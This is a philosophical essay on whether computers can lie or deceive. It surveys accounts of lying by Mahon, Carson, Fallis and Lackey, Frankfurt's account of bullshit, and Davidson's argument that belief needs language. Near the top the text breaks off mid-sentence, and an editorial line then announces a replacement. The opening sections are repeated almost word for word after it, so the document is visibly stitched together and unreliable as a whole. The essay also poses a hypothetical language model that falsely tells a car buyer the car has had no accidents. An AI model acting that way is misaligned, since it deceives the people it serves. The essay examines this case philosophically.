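# Whether a computer can lie, and whether deception requires grasping truth

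## What are lying and deceiving, and why might a computer be incapable of them?

Philosophers usually define lying as making a statement that one believes to be false so that somebody else will believe it. Deceiving is intentionally causing somebody to hold a false belief, with or without words, while knowing or believing that it is false. Both definitions depend on what the person believes and is trying to do, so it is hard to say whether a computer can lie or deceive. A computer can print a false sentence and a reader can believe it, but it is much less clear that the computer believes the sentence is false, or believes anything at all.

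The philosopher John Morris argued in 1976 that computers can lie. Castro (2020), in *Lying, computers and self-awareness*, revisited the question and answered that they cannot. People can disagree about this because they have different views of computers or of lying, and philosophers disagree a good deal about lying.

### The traditional definition of a lie

James Edwin Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, splits the traditional definition of lying into four conditions, and someone must meet all four to be lying.

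- The speaker makes a statement, using words or other conventional signs such as Morse code or a nod. A man who wears a wig may fool people about his hair, but he states nothing, so he tells no lie.
- The speaker believes the statement to be false. If George tells Hillary that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and he believes it, he is not lying even if there are none.
- The speaker addresses the statement to another person. Suppose Mickey thinks the FBI is tapping his phone, and he gives his friend Danny a false time for a pick-up in order to mislead the agents. He does not lie to the agents, because he is not talking to them.
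- The speaker intends the addressee to believe the statement. Sophie tells Nicole that she got no homework today, hoping Nicole will believe it. Sophie has lied even if Nicole doesn't believe a word. An actor who speaks a false line on stage normally has no such hope and does not lie.

Read literally, the phrase "another person" restricts lying to persons. (Mahon puts robots, along with goldfish and dogs, among the non-persons to whom nobody can lie.) But that would rule out computers by wording alone, without giving any reason why a computer should fail the other conditions.

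Under the traditional definition, a lie doesn't have to be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall", set in the Spanish Civil War, Fascist officers ask a condemned prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, where his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding. Ibbieta believes that Gris is at his cousins' house, and he sends the officers to the cemetery to make fools of them. But Gris has quarrelled with his cousins and moved to the cemetery, where the soldiers find him. Ibbieta told the truth by accident, but he still lied under the traditional definition.

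Some philosophers think that a speaker who means to say something false but accidentally says something true has only tried to lie. Thomas Carson imagines two anglers whose lines have crossed, so that each is wrong about which fish he caught. One goes home and boasts of catching a big fish. He believes he caught the small one, but he did catch the big one. Carson calls this an attempted lie. Viebahn reviews surveys about such cases in *What does it take to tell a lie?* When Turri and Turri (2015) asked people directly about such a speaker, more than 80 per cent said that he had lied. When the same researchers offered a choice between "actually did lie" and "only thinks he lied", 90 per cent picked the second. Wiegmann and colleagues (2016) suspected that people were using the second answer to signal that the statement was true. They rewrote both answers to mention that it was true, and a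 clear majority then said that he had lied. Ordinary usage therefore seems to support Sartre's view that such a speaker lies. If so, checking an utterance against the facts is not enough to identify a lie, and a computer's false sentences do not by themselves show that it has lied.

A person can also deceive without lying, by choosing a true statement that will mislead. Viebahn describes a dying woman who asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw him in good health yesterday but knows that he died soon afterwards. Answering "He's fine" would be a lie, but if the doctor instead says "I saw him yesterday and he was fine", which is true, most people would say that she misled the woman without lying. The distinction is a little unclear. In one study, people rated fifteen stories in which a speaker only hinted at a falsehood, and they called just two of the speakers liars. When Wiegmann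 repeated the study with the speaker's deceptive aim stated explicitly, the ratings for nine of the fifteen fell on the "lie" side of the scale.

### What it takes to make a statement

The first condition looks like the easy one for a computer, which produces sentences all day. It is harder than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as commonly accepted a definition that Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan published in 1977. It concerns a speaker *x*, a hearer *y* and a proposition *p*. (A proposition is what a sentence says, the thing that can be true or false and that people believe or deny.) In slightly plainer words than theirs, *x* states *p* to *y* when

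- *x* believes that some expression *E*, in some language *L*, has a standard use in which it expresses *p*; and
- *x* utters *E* in order to make *y* believe that *x* meant *E* in that standard use.

On this definition, to make any statement, sincere or not, a speaker must have a belief about language and must intend the hearer to believe something about the speaker's own intention. A computer without beliefs therefore can neither lie nor make an honest statement.

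That may be too strict. A three-year-old who denies having eaten the chocolate presumably has no opinion about the standard uses of expressions, yet most people would say she had stated something. But Chisholm and Feehan require even more for an assertion, a speech act that puts a proposition forward as true and makes the speaker answerable for it. On their view, as Mahon explains in *Contemporary Approaches to the Philosophy of Lying*, the speaker must also believe that the hearer has good reason to take him as sincere. When the comedian David Letterman called his rival Jay Leno a humanitarian on television, he made a statement but asserted nothing. The British minister John Profumo did make an assertion when he told the House of Commons in 1963 that there was no impropriety in his acquaintance with Christine Keeler, and he lied, since he had had an affair with her.

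### Does a liar have to intend to deceive?

Most of the recent argument about lying concerns the fourth condition. Carson supplied the best-known counterexample. A dean has conclusive evidence that a student cheated but punishes only students who confess, and the student knows this. The student says, "I did not cheat." Neither believes it, and each knows that the other doesn't, yet it sounds like a lie. Philosophers call this a bald-faced lie. In another of Carson's cases, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Lying and Deception* quotes, a witness to a murder denies having seen it because the defendant would otherwise kill him. He says this to save his life and doesn't care whether anyone believes him.

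If these are lies, something other than the intention to deceive has to separate lying from joking and acting. Carson (2008), in *Liar Liar*, proposes that the liar *warrants*, or guarantees, the truth of what he says. Roy Sorensen thinks it is enough to assert what one does not believe. Under Don Fallis's 2012 definition, the liar intends to break the conversational norm against communicating falsehoods. Andreas Stokke thinks the liar proposes that everyone treat something he disbelieves as common ground, meaning what the parties accept for the purposes of the conversation.

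Jennifer Lackey and Mahon resist this argument in different ways. Lackey (2013) agrees that the student does not expect to be believed, but she requires only that a liar intend "to be deceptive". She counts concealing information as deceptive, and the student is concealing his confession. Fallis (2015) replied that bald-faced lies are not deceptive. Mahon doubts that the student does what Carson and Stokke say he does, because it is hard to guarantee that something is true to a man when you know he knows it is false. On common ground, Mahon points out that two party guests can keep talking about "the man drinking a martini" when both know there is no martini in the glass. If the student is only proposing a pretence of that kind, he isn't asserting anything, and it isn't obvious that he wants more than a pretence. Harris, in *Intentionalism and bald-faced lies*, suggests that some bald-faced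 liars really are trying to deceive, irrationally.

I find the replies weaker than the examples would be a first-person remark, so the evidence had better speak through

The draft above broke off mid-sentence. This is the complete section, which replaces it.

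## What are lying and deceiving, and why might a computer be incapable of them?

Philosophers usually define lying as making a statement that one believes to be false so that somebody else will believe it. Deceiving is intentionally causing somebody to have a false belief, with or without words, while knowing or believing that it is false. Both definitions depend on what a person believes and intends, so it is hard to say whether a computer can do either. A computer can print a false sentence and a reader can believe it, but it is much less clear that the computer believes the sentence is false, or believes anything at all.

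The philosopher John Morris argued in 1976 that computers can lie. Castro (2020), in *Lying, computers and self-awareness*, returned to the question and answered that they cannot. People can disagree about this because they hold different views of computers or of lying, and philosophers disagree a good deal about lying.

### The traditional definition of a lie

James Edwin Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) splits the traditional definition of lying into four conditions. A person must meet all four to be lying.

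- The speaker makes a statement, using words or other conventional signs such as Morse code or a nod. A man who wears a wig may fool people about his hair, but he states nothing, so he tells no lie.
- The speaker believes the statement to be false. If George tells Hillary that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and he believes it, he is not lying even if there are none.
- The speaker addresses the statement to another person. Suppose Mickey thinks the FBI is tapping his phone, and he gives his friend Danny a false time for a pick-up in order to mislead the agents. He does not lie to the agents, because he is not talking to them.
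- The speaker intends the addressee to believe the statement. Sophie tells Nicole that she got no homework today, hoping Nicole will believe it. Sophie has lied even if Nicole doesn't believe a word. An actor who speaks a false line on stage normally has no such hope and does not lie.

Read literally, the phrase "another person" restricts lying to persons. Mahon counts robots, along with goldfish and dogs, among the non-persons to whom nobody can lie. But this restriction would exclude computers by definition, without giving a reason why a computer should fail the other conditions.

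The traditional definition of lying doesn't require the statement to be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall", Fascist officers ask a condemned prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, where his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding. Ibbieta believes that Gris is with his cousins, but he tells the officers that Gris is in the cemetery, to make fools of them. But Gris has quarrelled with his cousins and moved to the cemetery, where the soldiers find him. On the traditional definition, Ibbieta lied even though what he said was true.

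Some philosophers think Ibbieta only tried to lie. Thomas Carson imagines two anglers whose lines have crossed, so that each is wrong about which fish he caught. One boasts of catching a big fish. He believes he caught the small one, but he actually caught the big one. Carson calls this an attempted lie. Viebahn's *What does it take to tell a lie?* reviews surveys on this point. The results varied with the wording of the question. When Turri and Turri (2015) asked people directly about such a speaker, more than 80 per cent said that he had lied. When they offered a choice between "actually did lie" and "only thinks he lied", 90 per cent picked the second. Wiegmann and colleagues (2016) suspected that people were using the second answer to signal that the statement was true. They rewrote both answers to mention its truth, and a clear majority said that he had lied. Ordinary usage therefore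 seems to favour the traditional view that Ibbieta lied. If so, checking an utterance against the facts is not enough to identify a lie, and a computer's false sentences do not by themselves show that it has lied.

People can also deceive without lying, by saying something true but misleading. Viebahn describes a dying woman who asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw him in good health yesterday but knows that he died soon afterwards. If the doctor answers "He's fine", she lies. If she answers "I saw him yesterday and he was fine", her answer is true, and most people would say that she misled the woman without lying. The distinction is not always clear. In one study, people rated fifteen stories in which a speaker only implied a falsehood, and they called just two of the speakers liars. Wiegmann repeated the study with versions that made the speaker's deceptive aim explicit,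 and the ratings for nine of the fifteen fell on the "lie" side of the scale.

### What it takes to make a statement

The first condition looks like the easy one for a computer, which can produce sentences all day. It is harder than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as commonly accepted a definition that Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan published in 1977. It concerns a speaker *x*, a hearer *y* and a proposition *p*. (A proposition is what a sentence says, the thing that can be true or false and that people believe or deny.) In slightly plainer words than theirs, *x* states *p* to *y* when

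- *x* believes that some expression *E*, in some language *L*, has a standard use in which it expresses *p*; and
- *x* utters *E* in order to make *y* believe that *x* meant *E* in that standard use.

So to make any statement, sincere or not, a speaker must have a belief about language and must intend the hearer to form a belief about the speaker's own intention. On this definition, a computer without beliefs can neither lie nor make an honest statement.

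That requirement may be too strict. A three-year-old who denies having eaten the chocolate presumably has no opinion about the standard uses of expressions, yet most people would still say that she had stated something. Chisholm and Feehan require even more for an assertion, which is a speech act that puts a proposition forward as true and makes the speaker answerable for it. Mahon explains in *Contemporary Approaches to the Philosophy of Lying* that, on their view, the speaker must also believe that the hearer has good reason to take him as sincere. By this standard, the comedian David Letterman made a statement but asserted nothing when he called his rival Jay Leno a humanitarian on television. The British minister John Profumo did make an assertion when he told the House of Commons in 1963 that there was no impropriety in his acquaintance with Christine Keeler, and it was a lie because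 he had had an affair with her.

### Does a liar have to intend to deceive?

Most of the recent argument about lying concerns the fourth condition. In Carson's best-known counterexample, a dean has watertight evidence that a student cheated, but he punishes only students who confess. The student knows this and says, "I did not cheat." Neither of them believes it, and each knows that the other doesn't, yet it sounds like a lie. Philosophers call this a bald-faced lie. In another of Carson's cases, quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Lying and Deception*, a witness to a murder denies having seen it because the defendant would otherwise kill him. The denial saves his life even if nobody believes it.

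If these are lies, something other than the intention to deceive has to separate lying from joking and acting. In *Liar Liar*, Carson (2008) proposes that the liar *warrants*, or guarantees, the truth of what he says. Roy Sorensen thinks asserting what one does not believe is enough. Don Fallis (2012) defines lying in terms of the conversational norm against communicating falsehoods, which the liar intends to break. Andreas Stokke holds that the liar proposes adding something he disbelieves to the common ground, which is what the parties accept for the purposes of the conversation.

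Lackey (2013) grants that a liar need not intend to deceive the hearer, but she still requires that he intend "to be deceptive". She counts concealing information as a way of being deceptive, and the student is withholding his confession. Fallis (2015) replied that bald-faced lies are not deceptive. Mahon doubts that the student does what Carson and Stokke say he does. It is hard to guarantee the truth of something to a man who, as you know, knows that it is false. People can also treat something as common ground while knowing it is false, as when two party guests go on talking about "the man drinking a martini" though both know that there is no martini in the glass. If the student is only proposing a pretence of that kind, he isn't asserting anything, and it isn't obvious that he wants more than a pretence. Harris, in *Intentionalism and bald-faced lies*, suggests that some bald-faced liars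 are in fact trying to deceive, though irrationally.

Viebahn has a decent answer to the charge that the student asserts nothing. The dean can sensibly ask "Are you sure you didn't cheat?", but nobody can sensibly ask that sort of question of someone who is merely acting. A stranger example, from Vladimir Krstić, is a problem for Lackey's definition. A murderer is hiding in Pinocchio's house. When the police come to the door, Pinocchio says the man isn't there, knowing that they will see his nose grow and realize the man is there. Pinocchio is trying to help the police, and Krstić (2021) insists that he is neither misleading them nor concealing anything from them.

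Surveys give Krstić some support. Arico and Fallis (2013), in *Lies, damned lies, and statistics*, found that ordinary English speakers count bald-faced lies as lies. That alone doesn't show that people think a lie can lack deceptive intent, because people in a later study by Jörg Meibauer said that bald-faced liars both lie and intend to deceive. But when asked about Pinocchio, most people said that he lied, and most said that he did not intend to deceive the police. So lying may well not require an intention to deceive, though the clearest evidence comes from a fantastical case. Dropping this requirement would remove one obstacle to a computer lying, but a lie would still require a statement or assertion, and some mismatch between what the speaker says and what the speaker believes.

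### Disbelief, or only a lack of belief?

Philosophers disagree about how large that mismatch must be. On the traditional definition, a liar believes the statement is false. For Carson, it is enough that the speaker does not believe it is true, or thinks it is probably false. Seana Shiffrin similarly holds that people lie when they flatly assert something they have no view on. Harry Frankfurt uses a separate term, "bullshit", for speech produced without concern for whether it is true. A salesman who tells a buyer that a car has never crashed, without ever having looked at its history, would be lying according to Carson and Shiffrin but not on the traditional definition.

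Whether lying requires believing that a statement is false, or only not believing that it is true, matters more for computers than for people. A sceptic can deny that any computer believes something is false, but even a toaster meets the weaker condition, because it has no beliefs. Carson and Shiffrin presumably have in mind a speaker who could have formed an opinion and didn't. But if the weaker condition is the right one, a sceptic can't conclude that computers are incapable of lying just because they have no beliefs.

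### Deceiving

Deceiving, unlike lying, has to succeed. Ibbieta lied to the officers but did not deceive them about where Gris was, because what they came to believe was true. A person can also deceive without stating anything, like the man in one of Immanuel Kant's examples who packs his bags as if for a journey in order to catch a thief. A deceiver doesn't have to say anything false, as the dying woman's doctor shows, or address the person being deceived, so Mickey can deceive the FBI agents even though he cannot lie to them.

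The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses several amendments to the traditional definition of deceiving. Carson again doesn't require the deceiver to believe that what he says is false. On his view, if Michael persuades Gertrude that a bridge is safe when he has no idea whether it is, and it turns out to be dangerous, he has deceived her. Others add that the deceiver must cause the false belief by giving evidence. On this view, a surgeon who operates on Ben's brain and makes him believe there are vampires in England hasn't deceived him, but someone who convinces him of it by writing a book has.

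The most important amendment here concerns whether deception must be intended. Suppose Steffi tells Paul that there is a talk on "Lewis and the Christians" on Friday. She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul comes away expecting C. S. Lewis. Chisholm and Feehan hold that a person can deceive unintentionally, so on their view Steffi has deceived Paul. Carson, Jennifer Saul, Paul Faulkner and many others say that she has only misled him, because deceiving, like lying, must be intentional. The disagreement is partly about how to use a word, but anyone who calls a computer deceptive still needs to say which usage they mean. The same applies to anyone using a functional account, which defines deception by what a behaviour is for rather than by intention.

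### Three programs that sell a car

Suppose a dealer wants to sell a used car that has been in a crash, and he can choose from three programs to answer buyers' questions.

Program A always prints "This car has had no accidents". It prints this about every car, whatever has happened to it.

Program B reads the car's accident record and, when the record shows a crash, prints the same denial because a programmer wrote that rule.

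Program C is a language model. The dealer gives it the record and tells it to sell the car. Nobody tells it to deny anything, but it writes "This car has had no accidents".

The buyer reads the same six words each time and forms the same false belief. If deception requires no intention, and if a program can count as a deceiver, then all three programs deceive the buyer. If deception does require an intention, someone has to show that the program has one. A human may also be lying through the program, as a dealer does by installing Program A so that buyers will believe its output. Program B's programmer may well be lying too. It is harder to identify a human liar behind Program C, because the dealer asked for a sale rather than a denial, and the people who built the model know nothing about the car.

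Program B illustrates what philosophers mean by syntax and semantics. Syntax is the form of symbols, together with the rules for manipulating them by form alone. B looks for the letters "crash" in the record, and if we replaced them with "xqz" in both the record and the rule, B would run exactly as before. Semantics is what the symbols mean or refer to, here a collision between a car and something hard. The record is *about* that collision, and philosophers call this aboutness intentionality. A symbol has derived intentionality if it gets its aboutness from an interpreter or maker, as ink on paper does. A system has original intentionality if its states are about things in their own right, as people's thoughts seem to be.

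Program C contains no such rule. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, that its developers train to predict text. They split huge amounts of writing into short pieces, have the network estimate which piece comes next, and adjust the numbers to make the right piece more likely. Usually they then train it further to answer in ways that they or their raters prefer. To write a reply, the model computes a probability for every possible next piece, a procedure picks one, and the cycle repeats. Nobody wrote code for hiding crashes, but every step is still arithmetic on numbers that represent pieces of text.

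### The argument that a program cannot lie

The case against all three programs runs as follows.

1. A liar says what it takes to be false.
2. Taking something to be false requires grasping what it means.
3. A program only manipulates symbols by their form.
4. Manipulating symbols by their form does not suffice for grasping what they mean.

So nothing lies merely by running a program.

The word "merely" limits the conclusion, so it does not follow that no computer can lie. Somebody could accept every premise and still think that a computer with cameras and wheels, or one with a long history of dealing with cars and buyers, can grasp what "crash" means because it has something more than its program. The argument is even compatible with people running programs in their heads, as long as those programs alone don't explain how people understand anything.

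The obvious opponents of this argument are functionalists, who hold that a mental state is defined by what causes it, what it causes and how it interacts with other states, whatever it is made of. For a functionalist, the belief that the car has crashed is roughly a state that reading the record tends to cause and that, combined with a desire to sell the car, tends to cause denials. Program A has nothing like this state, B has a crude fragment of it, and whether C has it depends on what happens inside the network. If having a belief is only a matter of having the right organisation, and a program can have that organisation, then the fourth premise is doubtful.

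Castro reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He describes a procedure for lying that uses two Turing machines (a Turing machine is an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols according to a fixed table of rules), and he argues that a Turing machine alone cannot carry it out. He thinks the difficulty is representing the machine's knowledge that it is lying. Since a single Turing machine can simulate any two, his argument must depend on this self-knowledge rather than on the number of machines. A liar would then need self-knowledge as well as a grasp of what the words mean.

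The first premise assumes the traditional view that a liar must believe that what it says is false. On Carson's and Shiffrin's weaker condition, a liar need only not believe that what it says is true. The second premise then no longer connects with the first, because failing to believe something requires no grasp of anything. The sceptic can repair the argument by appealing to the requirement that a liar state something. If Chisholm and Feehan are right, stating something requires a belief about what the words express. Program A has no beliefs, so it has not stated that the car is free of accidents and therefore has not lied about it. But the repair works only for people who accept that definition of a statement. Anyone who thinks that the three-year-old with chocolate on her face has stated something without a theory of English will want a better reason.

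## Must a liar grasp the truth?

Psychologists who study deception in young children often play a game with two cups. A child hides a sticker under one cup while an adult looks away. The adult then asks where it is, and the child keeps the sticker if the adult picks the wrong cup. Suppose Mei, who is three, puts the sticker under the red cup and says, "It's under the blue one." Whether she has to grasp the truth to do this depends on what "grasping the truth" means, and it could mean at least three things.

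- Something in Mei tracks where the sticker is. It varies with the sticker's position, much as the height of the mercury in a thermometer varies with the temperature.
- Mei believes that the sticker is under the red cup. Her belief combines with her desires and her other beliefs to explain what she does. A thermometer has no desires or other beliefs for its mercury to combine with.
- Mei has the concept of truth, or of belief. She understands that what a person thinks about the sticker can be right or wrong.

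On the traditional definition, lying requires belief, so tracking the matter isn't enough. The liar doesn't even have to track it accurately, since Ibbieta was wrong about where Gris was hiding and still lied. Lewis (2015) adds in *Origins of Lying* that someone who unknowingly says something false is not lying.

It is less clear whether a liar needs the concept of truth. Under the traditional definition, a liar believes the statement to be false, which can be read in two ways. On the lighter reading, Mei meets this condition if she says that the sticker is under the blue cup while believing that it isn't. Her belief is about a sticker and a cup. On the heavier reading, she must also believe that her statement is false, which requires the concept of falsity. Adult liars normally satisfy both readings, so philosophers who discuss adults seldom have to choose between them.

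On the traditional definition, deceiving seems to require more. Mei has to intend the adult to have a false belief, so she has to be able to think about what someone else believes.

### Liars and bullshitters

In "On Bullshit", an essay from the 1980s published as a book in 2005, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt writes that it is "impossible for someone to lie unless he thinks he knows the truth" (reproduced in Batista, 2020). On his account, a liar wants to put a particular falsehood where the truth would otherwise be in someone's beliefs. To do that, the liar needs a view about what the truth is and has to make the falsehood fit around it.

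Frankfurt therefore thinks that liars respect the truth in a way. The liar and the honest speaker are on opposite sides "in the same game", in his phrase quoted by Prospect, because each responds to the facts as he understands them. The bullshitter disregards the facts. One of Frankfurt's examples is a Fourth of July orator who goes on about the Founding Fathers and divine guidance. The orator wants the audience to think of him as a patriot, not to deceive them about American history, and he picks his sentences for that effect, whether or not they are true.

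Frankfurt's phrase "thinks he knows" is too strong if taken literally. Suppose a walker thinks a footbridge is probably closed and tells a rival that it is open. Most people would call that a lie, even though the walker doesn't think he knows whether the bridge is closed. Frankfurt's claim is more plausible if it means that a liar must have some view and must contradict it.

A speaker who has no view is harder for Frankfurt to classify. Suppose a tourist asks a man the way to the station. The man has no idea, but he hates to look ignorant, so he says, "Second on the left." Shiffrin would say he is lying, because she counts flat assertions by people with no view on the matter as lies. On Frankfurt's account he is not lying, and he may not be bullshitting either, because someone can have no view about whether something is true and still care whether it is. Perhaps he likes the tourist and would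 have given the right directions if he had known them.

A person can also believe that a statement is false and not care whether it is. An advertiser who knows that a cream doesn't remove wrinkles, but would have written the same advertisement if it did, says something he believes is false without caring that it is false. Frankfurt later accepted that somebody can lie and bullshit at once. So the contrast between liars and bullshitters conflates what speakers believe with what they care about. Of the two, only belief matters to the traditional definition of lying.

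Even the man who gives directions grasps some truth. He knows that he doesn't know the way, and he hides this from the tourist. Frankfurt similarly says that bullshitters conceal that they are not much interested in whether their statements are true. Reitsma (2025), in *Bullshitting as Deceptive Insinuation*, reads him as treating both lying and bullshitting as forms of deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a related example. A beggar with no children says, "All my children need medical attention," while thinking that this is neither true nor false because he has no children. He doesn't believe that his statement is false, so on the traditional definition he is not lying. But he believes he has no children, and he wants passers-by to believe that he has some.

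Weakening the belief condition on lying therefore may not demand much less of the liar. The man in the street lacks a belief about the station, but he believes that he lacks one, which requires the concept of belief. Without that concept, he would just be making confident noises about a station, and it would no longer be obvious why anyone would call him a liar.

### Davidson's argument

Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, argued that nobody can have beliefs without the concept of belief. If he is right, no liar can believe that the sticker is under the red cup without understanding that beliefs can be false. Davidson made the argument briefly in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and more fully in a 1982 essay.

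In *Rational Animals*, Davidson starts with a story by the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat, which runs towards an oak but swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple. The dog barks up the oak, and Malcolm says that it thinks the cat went up the oak. Davidson points out that this oak is also the oldest tree in sight, and asks whether the dog thinks that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. The question would have an answer if it were about a person, but he can't make sense of it for a dog. He also doubts that the dog can think of anything as a tree, because that would require many other beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and that they burn. Davidson admits that these considerations show at most that there can't be *much* thought without language.

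His main argument goes as follows.

1. Anyone who has beliefs can be surprised.
2. Being surprised involves coming to believe that one's earlier belief was false, so it requires the concept of belief.
3. A belief is a state that can be true or false, so having the concept of belief requires having the contrast between what somebody believes and what is actually the case.
4. Only a creature that communicates in language has that contrast.

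So only creatures with language have beliefs.

Davidson illustrates the first two steps with a coin. He believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. Without a belief about the coin, he might have been startled, but he could not have been surprised. Surprise also requires him to notice the difference between what he believed and what he believes now, not just to lose the first belief, and noticing this is itself a belief about a belief. Davidson claims that nobody could have a general stock of beliefs without sometimes being surprised in this way, not that people think about their own beliefs every time they think about anything.

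The third step follows fairly directly. When Davidson finds the pocket empty, he comes to think his earlier belief did not fit the state of his finances. He therefore has the idea of a reality that doesn't depend on his beliefs, which is what he means by the concept of objective truth.

For the fourth step, "Thought and Talk" relies on how people interpret each other. Suppose a neighbour points at a heron and says, "Look, a stork." Either she has mistaken the bird for a stork, or she uses the word "stork" for herons. To choose between these explanations, a listener needs the idea that she can believe something false. Davidson thinks the idea of a false belief arises in this kind of interpretation.

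*Rational Animals* argues that communicating in language is enough to give someone the contrast between belief and truth. Two people can disagree only if they are thinking about the same proposition and share a world for it to be true or false of. But the fourth step is the claim that language is the only way to get the contrast, and Davidson admits he doesn't know how to show this. He offers an analogy instead. A man bolted to the ground could tell an object's direction but not its distance. If he could move, he could take a second sighting and work out the distance. In the same way, Davidson suggests, two creatures who respond to the same object and talk to each other about it can get the idea of how the object is, apart from how it seems to either of them. He calls this triangulation. The analogy doesn't rule out other ways of getting the idea.

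### Can anyone have beliefs without the concept of belief?

The obvious objection is that dogs and babies seem to believe things. People explain what dogs do by saying what they want and believe. Davidson agrees that these explanations work and that nobody has a better general method for explaining animals. But he imagines an observer who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles and explains a missile's movements by saying that it wants to destroy an aeroplane. Davidson says the observer might be justified but would still be wrong. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because we reject the missile's desires on the grounds that engineers with desires of their own built it to move that way, and we have no comparable explanation for the dog. Davidson grants this difference, so his denial that dogs have beliefs has to rest on the argument about surprise.

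That argument has trouble with its first two steps. A dog that expects food in its bowl and finds the bowl empty might stop, sniff and go to look in the kitchen. It seems to have replaced one belief about food with another. Its behaviour doesn't require a further belief that the first one was false. Davidson could reply that the dog is startled rather than surprised, but then it is no longer clear that every believer can be surprised. If "surprise" only means reacting to an unexpected change, any believer can probably be surprised, but surprise doesn't require the concept of belief. If it means recognising one's own mistake, it does require the concept, but someone who thinks dogs have beliefs has no reason to agree that dogs must be able to do this.

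Davidson's best answer is that having beliefs takes more than replacing one state with another. A creature can learn, tell colours apart and respond to new things as it responded to old ones, and in his view none of this shows that it grasps the contrast between what it believes and what is so. He thinks that without this contrast, a change in the creature is only a change and not the correction of an error. But other people can surely judge that a creature was in error even if the creature can't. An old map can be wrong about a road without having the concept of a mistake. Maps don't have beliefs, so the example shows only that a thing can represent the world incorrectly without that concept, but Davidson still needs to give a further reason why beliefs should be different.

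Tyler Burge makes this point at length in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). He argues that Davidson and many other philosophers over-intellectualise the mind by requiring a creature to think about the conditions for representing the world before it can represent the world at all. His main evidence comes from the psychology of perception. When a ball rolls towards an animal, its image on the animal's retina grows, but the animal's visual system represents a ball of constant size coming closer. This representation can be accurate or inaccurate even if the animal has no concept of accuracy. Davidson's defenders can fairly reply that perceiving is not believing, since Davidson never denied that animals discriminate shapes and sizes. But they then need an argument that begins with belief itself, which the argument from surprise was supposed to provide.

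A story by Donald Weiss, which Davidson discusses, raises a different problem. Arthur is a "superdog" from another planet who hatches on Earth, alone and without language. One day he heats a piece of shiny metal and finds that he can't hammer it into shape. He paces, sits still for fifteen minutes, leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Weiss thinks that Arthur has been reflecting on his own beliefs. Davidson agrees that if Arthur is surprised, he has reflective thoughts, but objects that Weiss's description begs the question. Perhaps it does, but anyone who can conceive of Arthur being surprised should doubt that only language can supply the concept of belief.

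Roskies argues in *Davidson on Believers* that Davidson uses "concept of belief" in more than one sense, and that his argument is unsound if the phrase keeps any one sense throughout. Experiments with children help show why. In a 1983 test, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children about a boy called Maxi, who puts chocolate in a cupboard and goes out. While he is away, his mother moves it to another cupboard. When researchers ask where Maxi will look, most three-year-olds choose the cupboard where the chocolate now is, and most five-year-olds choose the one where he left it. Psychologists use tests like this to measure theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, including false ones, to other people.

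If having the concept of belief means being able to pass Maxi's test, most three-year-olds lack it. But three-year-olds talk about where things are and what they want, and it would be bizarre to say that they believe nothing. Davidson could say that the concept requires much less. In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that fifteen-month-old infants looked longer when an actor searched for a toy in a place where she had no reason to think it was, as if they had expected her to act on her false belief. Attempts to repeat such findings have had mixed results. But if the findings hold, the infants have some grasp of false belief with hardly any language, which casts doubt on the fourth step of Davidson's argument. His premises all look true only if "concept of belief" means something demanding at one step and something undemanding at another, and then the conclusion doesn't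 follow.

There may also be stages between having no concept of belief and having a complete one. In *Awareness of Belief*, Butterfill imagines that Tom thinks it isn't raining and knows that Molly thinks it is. Tom understands that people can have different beliefs. Davidson would say Tom must also understand that either he or Molly is wrong, because for Davidson understanding belief includes understanding that beliefs are true or false. Others think a child could notice that Molly's opinion differs from Tom's without yet thinking of either as an error, as one might notice that Molly likes olives and Tom doesn't.

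So Davidson has not shown that a liar needs the concept of truth just to have beliefs. A liar could still need it if lying and deceiving involve plans about what other people believe.

### How many beliefs about beliefs does a deceiver need?

In a 1983 article on animal behaviour, Daniel Dennett classified intentional systems by order. ("Intentional" here refers to being about something, not only to doing things on purpose.) A *first-order* system has beliefs and desires, but none about beliefs and desires. A *second-order* system has beliefs and desires about beliefs and desires, its own or somebody else's. A *third-order* system can want somebody to believe that it wants something, and higher orders continue the pattern.

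There are several ways to explain why Mei said that the sticker was under the blue cup.

- She wants the adult to lift the blue cup, and has found that saying "blue" makes adults do that. This is a first-order explanation, because her desire is about what the adult does.
- She wants the adult to believe that the sticker is under the blue cup. This explanation is second-order.
- She wants the adult to believe that *she* believes that the sticker is under the blue cup. This one is third-order.

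Under the traditional definition of deceiving, Mei needs at least a second-order intention. If she only wants to move the adult's hand towards the blue cup, she may well cause a false belief, but she hasn't intended to. Under this first-order explanation, Mei can still have beliefs of her own and know exactly where the sticker is.

A second-order intention nearly requires an understanding that beliefs can be false. Mei thinks the sticker is under the red cup, and she wants the adult to think it is under the blue one. In principle she could want this without putting the two together and thinking, "Then he'll be wrong." She would then be rather like Butterfill's Tom, who knows that people's opinions differ but doesn't think any of them are mistaken. Still, it is hard to imagine her getting very far as a deceiver. To plan what the adult will do next, she has to expect him to act on his belief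 even though the sticker is somewhere else, which is what Maxi's test measures.

Some lies require more than a second-order intention. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a crime boss named Maximilian suspects that his henchman Alessandro is a police informant, but tells him, "There are no informants in my organization." If Alessandro is an informant, he can't believe this, and Maximilian isn't trying to make him. Maximilian wants Alessandro to believe that Maximilian believes it, which is a third-order intention. The traditional definition implies that Maximilian isn't lying, because he doesn't intend Alessandro to believe the statement itself. Bernard Williams and others would count this as lying, because they allow a liar to intend to mislead the hearer about what the speaker believes.

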